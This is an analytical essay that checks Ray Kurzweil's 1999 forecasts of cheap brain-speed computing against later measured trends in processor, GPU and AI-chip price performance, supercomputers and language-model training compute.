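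This is the weakest part of the theory. Nobody can measure order or chaos in Kurzweil's sense, so nobody can check whether the supply is unlimited. Computing also needs factories, electricity and money, which are limited, and his own explanation for the rising growth rate requires people to keep spending more. He gave a better answer in the 2001 essay, where he accepted that each technology eventually stops improving and argued that a new one then restores the growth. The four such changes on the chart are decent evidence that another could happen, but too few to show that a replacement will always arrive on time.

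### Why he assumed a doubling every year

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the area of a transistor was halving every 12 months. Many people reported that he changed this to 18 months in 1975, but Moore says he changed it to 24, which Kurzweil thought fitted the data better. Kurzweil reasoned that smaller transistors are also faster, because electrons have less distance to travel in them. He therefore counted two doublings every 24 months, one in density and one in speed, which meant that computing power doubled every 12 months.

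The calculation works only if a computer can use the extra transistors. Early computers gained mostly from faster circuits. In the 1990s advanced processors began to benefit from having more transistors too, through pipelining, which works on several calculations at once. Neural-network chips could benefit most, since they perform huge numbers of identical operations that don't have to wait for one another. Doubling the number of processors on such a chip roughly doubles the work it does.

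Kurzweil suggested that his chart might bend upward because designers were learning to exploit density as well as speed. If so, the acceleration could happen only once. After designers had made full use of both, the doubling time would stay at 12 months. But the feedback from rising investment, which he emphasized later, implies that the doubling time would keep getting shorter.

The claim about transistor speed is also doubtful. If a transistor's area halves, its sides shrink by only about 30 percent. An electron then has about 70 percent as far to travel, which would make the transistor 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast. On that basis, computing power would rise 2.8 times every two years and double every 16 months. Shrinking the transistors would not be enough by itself, but better chip design could make up the difference. Kurzweil wrote more cautiously in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004)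 that new components were "substantially faster", partly because of "other innovations".

Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, criticized this kind of reasoning more generally. Moore's assumptions were about the cheapest way to manufacture chips, but other people extended his observation to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. This criticism applies less to Kurzweil's chart, which measures speed per dollar directly, than to his argument for the 12-month doubling, which starts from the number of transistors on a chip.

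### Counting the doublings

Kurzweil made separate calculations for neural-network chips, ordinary personal computers and memory.

| Hardware | Starting point | Doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural chips | 2 billion connection calculations per second for $2,000 in 1997 | 23, one a year | 1.7 × 10^16 per second in 2020 |
| Ordinary PC | 150 million cps in 1998 | 27, one a year | 2.0 × 10^16 cps in 2025 |
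| Memory | 5 billion bits for $1,000 in 1998 | 17, one every 18 months | 6.6 × 10^14 bits in 2023 |

The neural chips fall slightly short of the brain figure of 2 × 10^16, but at one doubling a year they would close the gap in three months.

Kurzweil preferred 2020 to 2025 because he expected that by 2020 most of the work computers did would be neural connection calculations, and that manufacturers would design machines for them. A neural chip performs only this simple calculation, so the same money buys more calculations than it would with an ordinary processor, which has to handle any kind of instruction.

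For the later date, Kurzweil counted one addition on an ordinary PC as equal to one of the brain's connection calculations. This favored the PC, since he acknowledged in a note that a 1998 PC needed several calculations to imitate a single connection. If it needed ten, a PC of the old design would match his figure for the brain in about 2028.

For memory, he assumed that the brain stores its knowledge in the strengths of its 100 trillion connections. He put the total at about a million billion (10^15) bits, or ten bits per connection. Seventeen doublings give two-thirds of that, which he rounded up. Memory would then have been the last requirement to be met, after speed. But he noted that electronic memory would run more than a billion times faster than the brain's, and that programmers can trade speed for memory, so he expected $1,000 to be enough to match the brain's memory before 2023.

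Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach the brain figure earlier because they were 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as personal computers. With speed doubling every year, a thousandfold lead amounts to about ten years, so supercomputers would reach the figure in about 2010. He also cited manufacturers' plans. IBM was building a machine capable of 10 trillion calculations per second and hoped to reach 100 trillion by about 2004, while the Japanese company NEC hoped to reach 32 trillion. IBM's 100-trillion machine would still have been 200 times too slow, and at one doubling a year its successors would have reached the brain figure in late 2011.

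Kurzweil was careless about prices. He began with $2,000 worth of neural chips and concluded that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020. Halving the budget takes one more doubling, so his figures give 2021 for $1,000 and 2019 for $4,000, the price in the 2019 chapter. The $1,000 in the table of contents is therefore probably the mistake. The error also affects his later predictions. The book predicts that $1,000 will buy the speed of about a thousand brains in 2029, which follows from ten doublings if $1,000 bought the speed of one brain in 2019. Starting from the 1997 chips, $1,000 would buy the speed of only about 215.

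### How much depends on the doubling time

Kurzweil allowed that he might be "off by a year or two", which is about enough to cover the imprecision about prices. A different doubling time would change the forecast date far more. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Pessimist*, used Tuomi's work to suggest that the true doubling time might be closer to three years, and pointed out how much this would affect Kurzweil's long-term predictions.

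Kurzweil's data support several growth rates for computing power per dollar, depending on which earlier machine one compares with the 1998 Pentium II. The table applies each rate to the neural chips of 1997 and gives the year when $1,000 would buy the computing power he estimated for the brain.

| Basis for the rate | Doubling time | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium PC, 1993 | 11 months | 2020 |
| Kurzweil's assumption | 12 months | 2021 |
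| Apple Macintosh II, 1987 | 14 months | 2026 |
| Transistor area halving every two years, with no other gains | 16 months | 2029 |
| Apple II, 1977 | 21 months | 2038 |
| Hollerith tabulator, 1908 | 27 months | 2052 |
| Kling's suggestion | 3 years | 2070 |

Comparisons between two machines are rough, but they clearly show that only the last few years of the chart support a doubling every 12 months. Using the average rate for the whole century would have delayed the forecast by about thirty years. Kurzweil could reasonably answer that growth had sped up, which would make the latest rate a better guide than an average that includes mechanical tabulators. But he would have to assume that the pace of the mid-1990s was a lasting change rather than a few unusually good years for chip makers, and in 1999 he had only about five years of data to tell which it was.

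## What computing has cost since 1999

Computing power per dollar kept doubling about every year until the mid-2000s, as Kurzweil had assumed, and then grew more slowly. The slowdown was severe for ordinary processors. For graphics and AI chips, which suit the simple arithmetic of neural networks, the doubling time settled closer to two years than one. The difference compounded over two decades, and a cheap computer in 2020 was several hundred times slower than he had predicted.

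### Measured doubling times

The longest record comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), for which the Yale economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. Kurzweil had timed additions, but Nordhaus estimated how quickly each machine could finish a set of standard tasks, which he changed as computers took on new kinds of work. On this measure, computing power per dollar doubled about every 11 months from 1985 to 1995 and about every 13 months from 1995 to 2006. Kurzweil's figure of 12 months therefore fits the years around 1999 well.

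The same data fit badly with Kurzweil's idea of steady acceleration. Nordhaus found that costs barely fell until about 1944. Computing power per dollar then doubled every 1.5 to 2 years until 1975, but over the next decade the doubling time rose to more than three years. The 1990s look like one of several fast periods, which makes the later slowdown less surprising.

Nordhaus's figures depend somewhat on the choice of test. He got a doubling time of 16 months for 1992 to 2002 with a benchmark designed for personal computers, compared with 13 months on his main measure. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* also says that data from an earlier version of his paper seem to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude. This is a reason to trust his growth rates more than his absolute speeds.

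*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the record to 2022 for processors alone, using scores from industry tests based on real programs. Averaged over four tests, the doubling time was 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015 and about 21 years from 2015 to 2022. The last figure exaggerates the slowdown because computing became more expensive on one of the tests. On a test of how much whole-number work a processor can do in total, the doubling time after 2015 was about six years.

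### Why ordinary processors slowed down

Until about 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making the chip hotter. Smaller transistors worked at lower voltages and used less power, so a chip's power consumption depended on its area, not on how many transistors it held. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended because voltages could not fall much further without transistors leaking current even when switched off. After that, increasing a chip's clock speed also made it hotter.

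A processor's clock sets how many steps, or cycles, it takes each second. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine went from 182 million cycles per second in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Two decades later, most desktop processors run at 3 to 6 billion. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. More cores speed up work that divides into independent parts, but they barely speed up a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

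This removed the half of Kurzweil's argument for a 12-month doubling that relied on faster transistors. Density alone gives a doubling every two years, which is close to the actual rate for the chips best able to use extra transistors.

### Graphics and AI chips

Those chips are graphics processors, designed to draw images by performing the same operation on many numbers at once. Neural networks use the same kind of calculation, so graphics processors are a fairer test of Kurzweil's preferred forecast than ordinary processors.

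Early measurements seemed to count against Kurzweil's forecast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported in *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that the cost of computing on the cheapest graphics processors was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. Its larger study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), used 38,138 prices for 352 graphics cards and found that the cost of standard 32-bit arithmetic fell tenfold in about 17 years, or by half every five years. The cheapest card at its launch price cost 3 cents per billion FLOPS, a record that had stood since 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone who could find a cheaper one, but nobody claimed the money.

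*Trends in GPU price performance*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found a much shorter doubling time of about 2.5 years. Epoch AI fitted a line through 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, while AI Impacts had followed only the cheapest cards on sale. When Epoch AI looked only at the best-value GPUs of each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, so the choice of cards explains part of the disagreement. For GPUs common in machine-learning research, it was 2.07 years.

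The newest study, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, covers 24 chips that companies buy specifically for AI, weighting each by how much buyers spent on it from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives that rate. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are weak evidence for a trend, because they cover only three years and most of the growth came in a single burst.

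| Study | Hardware | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Whole computers | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | Processors, average of four tests | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | The same | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest graphics cards, 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 5 years |
| Epoch AI | 470 graphics processors, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
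| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Apart from Nordhaus's, which ends in 2006, none of these studies found a doubling time close to 12 months.

### The projections against real machines

Kurzweil's $1,000, in 1999 dollars, was equivalent to about $1,290 in 2009, $1,530 in 2019 and $1,950 at the end of 2025. The table below adjusts for this inflation. It halves chip makers' FLOPS figures to get connection calculations, but for supercomputers it counts one FLOP as one calculation, as Kurzweil did. For graphics cards, it uses peak speeds and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Both choices favor his forecast.

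| Projection | What was available | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: 10^12 cps from a $1,000 PC | 3 × 10^10 from the processor, 10^12 with a graphics card | 30 times too slow, or no miss |
| 2010: 2 × 10^16 cps from a supercomputer | 2.6 × 10^15 | 8 times too slow, about 3 years late |
| 2019: 2 × 10^16 cps for $4,000 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 200 times too slow, about 15 years late |
| 2020: 2 × 10^16 cps for $1,000 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 800 times too slow, about 17 years late |
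| 2023: 10^15 bits of memory for $1,000 | 5 to 7 × 10^12 bits | 140 to 200 times too little, 17 to 19 years late |
| 2025: 2 × 10^16 cps from an ordinary $1,000 PC | 4 × 10^11 | 50,000 times too slow, about 90 years late |

Where hardware has not yet reached the projected level, the delay is estimated by assuming that growth continues at its measured rate. For the 2019 and 2020 projections, this is the recent rate for AI chips doing 8-bit arithmetic.

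**Personal computers.** The figures for ordinary processors are estimates that start from Kurzweil's 150 million cps in 1998, then apply Nordhaus's growth rate up to 2005 and Coyle and Hampton's rate for total whole-number work after that. By these estimates, a $1,000 PC in 2009 fell well short of the trillion cps Kurzweil had predicted. But AMD's Radeon HD 5850 graphics card, launched that September at $259, had a peak speed of about 2 trillion FLOPS, or a trillion connection calculations per second. A buyer could have put one in a PC and stayed within Kurzweil's budget. Few programs could use a graphics card for general work in 2009, but he had predicted only the speed, so the prediction deserves to count as correct.

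Ten years later the graphics card no longer rescues him. At 3 cents per billion FLOPS, $1,530 bought 5.1 × 10^13 FLOPS in 2019, or 2.6 × 10^13 connection calculations per second. The average doubling time since his starting point follows from a simple formula:

doubling time = years elapsed ÷ log2(final speed ÷ starting speed)

In 1997, by his account, $1,000 bought a billion connection calculations per second. Ignoring the small change in prices between 1997 and 1999, the calculation for 2020 is:

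23 ÷ log2(2.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9) = 23 ÷ 14.7 = 1.6 years, or about 19 months

Kurzweil expected 23 doublings in those 23 years, but there were between 14 and 15. The roughly eight missing doublings account for a factor of about 320 in the 800-fold shortfall. Most of the rest comes from his mistakenly switching from $2,000 worth of chips to a $1,000 computer.

The forecast for an ordinary PC in 2025 was off by much more. Modern processors can apply one instruction to several numbers at once, so their peak speeds are higher than the estimate in the table, perhaps by a factor of ten, but they would still be thousands of times too slow. Kurzweil had said that he trusted the neural-chip date more, and it did prove more accurate.

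Kurzweil based his memory projection on RAM, the fast memory that a computer works from. RAM cost roughly $2 to $3 a gigabyte in 2023, so his $1,000, equivalent to about $1,830 after inflation, bought between 600 and 900 gigabytes rather than the million billion bits (125 terabytes) he had projected. RAM per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 1998, while he had assumed it would double every 18 months.

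At around $15 a terabyte, the same money bought about 120 terabytes of hard disk space, almost exactly the amount Kurzweil projected. He had also said that programmers could trade speed for memory, but disks are too slow for any reasonable trade of this kind. Half a dozen large disks take about a day to read that much data once, while in his model the brain uses every connection 200 times a second.

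Kurzweil's best hardware forecast after 2009 was for supercomputers. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the world's fastest machines by how quickly they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. IBM had hoped to reach 100 trillion FLOPS by about 2004, and its Blue Gene/L passed that mark on the June 2005 list. In November 2010 China's Tianhe-1A led the list at 2.6 × 10^15 FLOPS, an eighth of his figure for the brain. Tianhe-2 passed the brain figure in June 2013 with 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPS. If each connection calculation counts as two FLOP, the first machine to reach the brain figure was Sunway TaihuLight in June 2016.

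Supercomputers came closer to Kurzweil's forecast than $1,000 computers did, partly because governments could spend more when prices fell too slowly, while the $1,000 budget was fixed. AI Impacts estimated that top supercomputers in 2017 cost about $3 per billion FLOPS. At that price, matching Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would cost about $60 million.

The top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS according to TOP500 (2026), about 110 times the brain figure. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it reached 22 petaflops, or 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPS, on a second test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. That was the best result in the world on the second test, but it is 1 percent of LineShine's main score and barely above the brain figure. If the brain's work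 is mostly communication between neurons, the second test may be the more relevant one.

### What counts as a calculation

Kurzweil did not say how precise a calculation had to be, and the precision assumed changes how far off his forecast was. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains that a 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. Neural networks rarely need that many, because a small error in one connection makes little difference among millions of others. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and have less data to move, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. AI chips have therefore moved to 16, 8 and even 4 bits.

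Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 of these "bit-operations" per second. Dividing that figure by the number of bits, and then by two because each connection calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, gives the number of connection calculations per second. This assumes that halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, which is roughly true of these chips.

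| One calculation is | Speed for $1,000 (1999 dollars) | Shortfall against the brain figure |
|---|---|---|
| An operation on an ordinary processor, 2025 | 4 × 10^11 | 50,000 times |
| A 32-bit connection calculation on a graphics card, early 2020 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 800 times |
| A 16-bit connection calculation on an AI chip, end of 2025 | 8.5 × 10^13 | 230 times |
| An 8-bit connection calculation, end of 2025 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 120 times |
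| A 4-bit connection calculation, end of 2025 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 60 times |
| An operation on a single bit, end of 2025 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 7 times |

Kurzweil's memory estimate allowed ten bits for the strength of each connection, which suggests that 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic is close to what his comparison needs and that 32-bit arithmetic is stricter than necessary. With 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 bought about a hundredth of the brain figure five years after the deadline. The forecast fails even in the last row, which is far too generous because a single one-bit operation cannot multiply a signal by a connection strength.

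Lower precision also changes the apparent rate of progress. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, from 2016, after adjusting for precision, which is a doubling every 21 months. The P100's fastest format used 16 bits and the GB300's uses 4, so counting operations regardless of their size makes the gain four times as large and shortens the doubling time to 15 months. Kurzweil's defenders could fairly choose the second figure, because the networks do run on the shorter formats. But designers can halve the format only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, so this source of gains can't last long.

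Kurzweil was right that manufacturers would design hardware specially for neural networks. AI Impacts describes Nvidia's Tensor Cores, parts of a chip that perform only Kurzweil's connection calculation. The first Nvidia chip with Tensor Cores had 640 of them.

Chipmakers' profits account for part of the remaining gap. The prices in Epoch AI's study include Nvidia's high margins, but the figure for Google's TPU v6e covers only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At that cost, $1,000 in 1999 dollars buys about 4.4 × 10^14 8-bit connection calculations per second, which cuts the shortfall from a factor of 120 to about 45. Kurzweil predicted a price, not a production cost, so his forecast still falls short, but the technology has improved more than the price reflects.

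The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters just as much. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOPS would probably be enough to match the brain, and at the end of 2025 the $4,000 in Kurzweil's forecast bought 1.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If Carlsmith's estimate is right and 8-bit operations count as FLOP, affordable brain-speed hardware has arrived, about six years after the date in the 2019 chapter. Kurzweil's broad idea would then have succeeded with two errors partly cancelling, since prices fell more slowly than he expected but matching the brain may take less computing than he thought.

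### The distance to the 2029 figure

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^19 cps in 2029, a thousand times his figure for the human brain. At the end of 2025, that sum bought 1.7 × 10^14 in 8-bit arithmetic. If performance per dollar grew by another 49 percent in 2026, it would still be about 80,000 times too low in December 2026, a gap of a little over 16 doublings. Closing that gap by the end of 2029 would require a doubling every ten weeks. At the present rate, $1,000 would buy roughly one twenty-fourth of the brain figure by the end of 2029 and would reach the predicted level in about 2055.

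Buyers who can spend far more than $1,000 can match Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that cost about $26,000 in 2025, performs about 10^15 8-bit connection calculations per second, so twenty of them reach that figure. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or 75,000 brains by Kurzweil's count. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. More computing power per dollar accounts for only about 1.5-fold of that growth, and higher spending by companies accounts for the rest.

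## How he expected hardware to become intelligence, and how it did

Kurzweil held that an intelligent machine needs the right formulas, knowledge, and computation. His price curves cover only computation, which he regarded as necessary but not sufficient. He could only suggest approaches researchers might take to get the formulas and the knowledge. Two of those approaches led to today's language models, but they depended on the total amount of computation used to train a network, which his price forecast leaves out.

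### Copying the brain

The most direct route was to copy the human brain, the one working example of human-level intelligence. Kurzweil suggested freezing the brain of someone who had agreed to it before dying, then scanning it one very thin slice at a time. A computer would assemble the scans into a three-dimensional map of every neuron and connection. He expected that MRI scanners would eventually do the same for living people. He thought scanners that could show single nerve fibres ten microns (a hundredth of a millimetre) thick would arrive by 2009.

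He described two uses for such maps. Engineers could study a sample of each brain region, which would be enough because the wiring within a region repeats, then work out how the region functions and build a better version. The company Synaptics had already made a chip in this way that imitated the first stages of vision. Engineers could also copy one person's whole brain, connection by connection, without understanding how it all works. The 2029 forecast relies on the first use, since Kurzweil expected people to start moving their minds into machines in large numbers only after 2050.

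### Training and evolving networks

Kurzweil also expected researchers to train networks of simulated neurons before they fully understood the real ones. A network starts with random connection strengths and gives random answers. A teacher shows it examples with the right answers, and an algorithm strengthens the connections that helped and weakens those that didn't. Kurzweil reported experiments in which networks learned their lessons even when the teacher was right only 60 percent of the time.

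Kurzweil wanted to use an evolutionary (or genetic) algorithm to determine which neurons should connect to which. Such an algorithm creates many random designs, tests them, and replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best. After thousands of generations, the remaining designs may be very good. His reason for this approach came from biology. By his count, human chromosomes hold about 12 billion bits, while a description of the brain's wiring would take about 3,000 trillion, or 250,000 times as many. Genes therefore cannot specify every connection, and he concluded that connections compete during gestation and early childhood, with the useful ones surviving.

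A laboratory in Kyoto, Advanced Telecommunications Research, already seemed to be doing all this. It planned an artificial brain with a billion electronic neurons and was using evolution to wire them. Hugo de Garis, who led the project, hoped to teach the machine basic language and then let it read the Web. Kurzweil expected the machine to be thousands of times as fast as a human brain, because it would have 1 percent as many neurons by his count and he believed that electronic neurons run a million times faster. That contradicts his own timetable, in which no supercomputer matches one brain until about 2010. The project ended around 2001 without producing such a machine.

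### Reading the world's literature

Neither training nor evolution supplies knowledge of the world. In the 1970s, programmers supplied it by interviewing specialists and typing in rules. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing meningitis, did at least as well as the doctors in one study. But Kurzweil saw two problems with this method: experts often can't explain how they reach a decision, and no list of rules covers every exception. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that birds can fly unless they are penguins, or dead, or have their feet stuck in cement.

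Kurzweil wanted machines to gather knowledge for themselves. He expected researchers to first combine several methods into a system that could understand language. Such systems would start reading the world's books, magazines and journals on their own in the 2010s, and later learn from the physical world. By 2029, computers would have read everything available.

### Why he allowed about ten years

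Kurzweil gives no calculation for the ten years he expected between affordable brain-speed hardware and machines passing the Turing test, but his chapters suggest how he thought researchers would use that time. He predicted that they would only be beginning to understand the brain's algorithms in 2019, and that by 2029 they would have decoded many of its regions, though fewer than half.

The machines would also need an education. In his talk from about 2001, which Edge published, Kurzweil said that a human-level machine might get a 20-year education in a few weeks or days. A machine as fast as a brain would presumably need the full 20 years. The $1,000 machine he expected in 2029 would be a thousand times faster than a brain and need about a week. He doesn't link education to the delay of about a decade between brain-speed hardware and human-level AI, but there is no better reason for that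 delay in his numbers.

### What researchers built

Training networks and having machines read turned out to be the same step. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns by predicting text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's connections to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Kurzweil had expected researchers to build a machine that understood language before having it read, whereas these models learned language by reading.

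Next-token prediction also removed an obstacle that Kurzweil knew well. He called a network's education "the most strenuous engineering task required". His own speech-recognition company had to provide thousands of hours of recorded speech and millions of words of text. With next-token prediction, the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens.

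The algorithm that adjusts the connections is back-propagation, which Kurzweil described in the book's appendix. A cruder method is to nudge each connection up and down and keep whichever change helps, but a network with a hundred billion connections would need a separate test for each one. Back-propagation starts from the error and calculates every correction in a single backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer. Kurzweil noted that the brain has no apparent mechanism for doing this. Neuroscience did influence neural networks, mainly through rough ideas from the 1940s to the 1960s, such as the simplified neuron, but the leading language models do not use circuits traced from a brain.

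Brain mapping has moved much more slowly than Kurzweil hoped. He was right that the most detailed maps would come from slicing brains. In 2024, researchers used this method to map the whole brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. Scans of living people are far coarser. In 2024, the Iseult scanner in France, the most powerful MRI machine for imaging people, resolved details of 0.2 millimetres, twenty times the size of the fibres he had expected scanners to show by 2009. He had answered sceptics by comparing brain mapping to the Human Genome Project, which also started slowly. Biologists finished the genome in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, but brain mapping has not sped up enough to make a complete human map likely soon.

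Evolutionary algorithms have also played only a small part in designing neural networks, the job Kurzweil expected them to do. Engineers choose how a network is wired, usually by repeating one layer design dozens of times, and training sets only the strengths of the connections. Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Evolutionary algorithms are still used in more specialized work. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to computer programs and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the variants that score best.

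Several of his smaller statements about software have held up better than the main routes:

- **Reading in the 2010s.** By 2018 programs matched human scores on a standard test of answering questions about short passages. An irrelevant extra sentence could still confuse them, so this was roughly right, and late in the decade.
- **Opaque knowledge.** He wrote that a network trained to recognize Sally's face contains nothing that explicitly mentions her deep-set eyes. Researchers still struggle to work out how large networks reach their answers.
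- **Bluffing.** He expected machines that learn by reading to be "good at faking it when they wander outside their areas of expertise". Anyone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference will recognize this.
- **Search combined with a network.** He suggested to Murray Campbell, who led IBM's Deep Blue team, that a chess program should search ahead as Deep Blue did but use a trained network to judge the positions it reached. He thought nobody had tried this. In fact Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, had built a backgammon program on similar lines in the early 1990s. But the idea was sound, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo used search and trained networks to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

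### Why training mattered more than a cheap device

Two rules of thumb show how much more computing a language model needs for learning than for talking:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × connections × tokens read

running FLOP ≈ 2 × connections × tokens written

Each connection takes two FLOP per token to run, and the backward pass in training adds another four. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion connections and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. To write ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, it needs 1.75 trillion connection calculations per second. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the brain figure. It is also not much more than the trillion per second that a $259 graphics card could do in 2009, though the card had far too little memory to hold the model. Training GPT-3 took as much computing as generating text at that speed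 for nearly 3,000 years.

Cheap hardware can run a conversational model long before it can train one in a practical amount of time. At the end of 2025, the $1,000 in Kurzweil's forecast bought enough 8-bit arithmetic to run about a hundred copies of GPT-3 at ten tokens a second each, if memory were no obstacle. Training GPT-3 on the same hardware would take about 30 years.

Kurzweil himself wrote that training a network takes a great deal of computing while using it is quick, and that machines can copy what they have learned, so "only one machine has to do the learning". When millions of users share the cost of one training run, a company can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The date at which training becomes possible therefore depends on the largest budgets as well as on the price of computing, and can't be predicted just from how much computing $1,000 buys.

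The shift to very large budgets took about a decade. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks, on two gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 45 million times as much computing to train. Computing per dollar improved less than a hundredfold in that time. Most of the remaining increase came from using many more chips for much longer.

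Those chips have to exchange corrections constantly, so companies put them close together in data centers. Kurzweil had described assembling a large machine from idle computers across the Internet, but those connections are too slow for training on this scale. The models most people use also run in data centers, where many users share the same chips. His hardware forecast was about a cheap personal machine with the speed of a brain, and that kind of machine has had little to do with the progress of AI so far.

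### Thirty years at the brain figure

Kurzweil forecast a speed, but multiplying the speed by time gives a total that can stand beside a training run. Thirty years is about a billion (10^9) seconds, so a brain working at his figure from birth to the age of 30 would perform:

2 × 10^16 calculations per second × 10^9 seconds = 2 × 10^25 calculations

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The near-perfect match is partly due to a difference in units. In FLOP, the lifetime total is 4 × 10^25, about twice the GPT-4 estimate, which is still very close. Later models have gone well past the lifetime total. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 12 lifetimes. It also found in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, a rate that would take the largest models of late 2026 beyond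 10^27 FLOP. Companies rarely publish these totals, so Epoch AI often infers them from the number of chips and the length of training.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because other estimates of the brain's speed give very different totals.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | Thirty years at that speed | Compared with training GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^24 FLOP | 1/20 |
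| Kurzweil, 1999 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 times |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^27 FLOP | 50 times |
| Dettmers | 10^30 FLOP | 50,000 times |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million, so one of them was likely to fall near the total for a famous model. People and language models also learn from different material. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 330 million words in 30 years, while Llama 3 was trained on tens of thousands of times as many. But a person also learns to see, walk and handle objects, and starts with a brain that evolution has already organized. Total training compute doesn't measure intelligence either. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

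The comparison does support the looser claim that networks became broadly capable with language at amounts of training not absurdly far from a plausible total for a human lifetime. Ajeya Cotra used lifetime totals of this kind in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast.

The brain figure also gives a reasonable date when applied to training. Performing 2 × 10^25 connection calculations in 100 days requires 2.3 × 10^18 per second. At Kurzweil's 1997 price for neural chips, a company with $100 million could have bought 10^14 per second, 14.5 doublings too few. If the speed that money could buy had doubled every year, $100 million would have been enough in about 2012. If it had doubled every 19 months, the average for graphics cards up to 2020, the date would have been 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The match deserves little credit as a prediction because the budget and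 the 100 days were chosen in hindsight, but it does show that, as with supercomputers, a large budget could make up for the slower fall in prices.

### Allen and Greaves on the "complexity brake"

The best-known attack on Kurzweil's software argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded an institute for brain research, and his colleague Mark Greaves. They argued that faster computers would not be enough without much smarter software, and that writing it would require a "massive acceleration" in the scientific understanding of the brain. They were disputing the singularity that Kurzweil had predicted for 2045, but their objection also applies to his forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029.

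They expected the reverse. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted their claim that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They called this the complexity brake. If they were right, knowledge of the brain would not grow exponentially just because scanners and computers improved exponentially.

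According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), Allen and Greaves argued that the software could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. They doubted the last because AI programs had always been brittle. The best medical programs of the day, they wrote, contained immense knowledge about the human body but could not deduce that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance.

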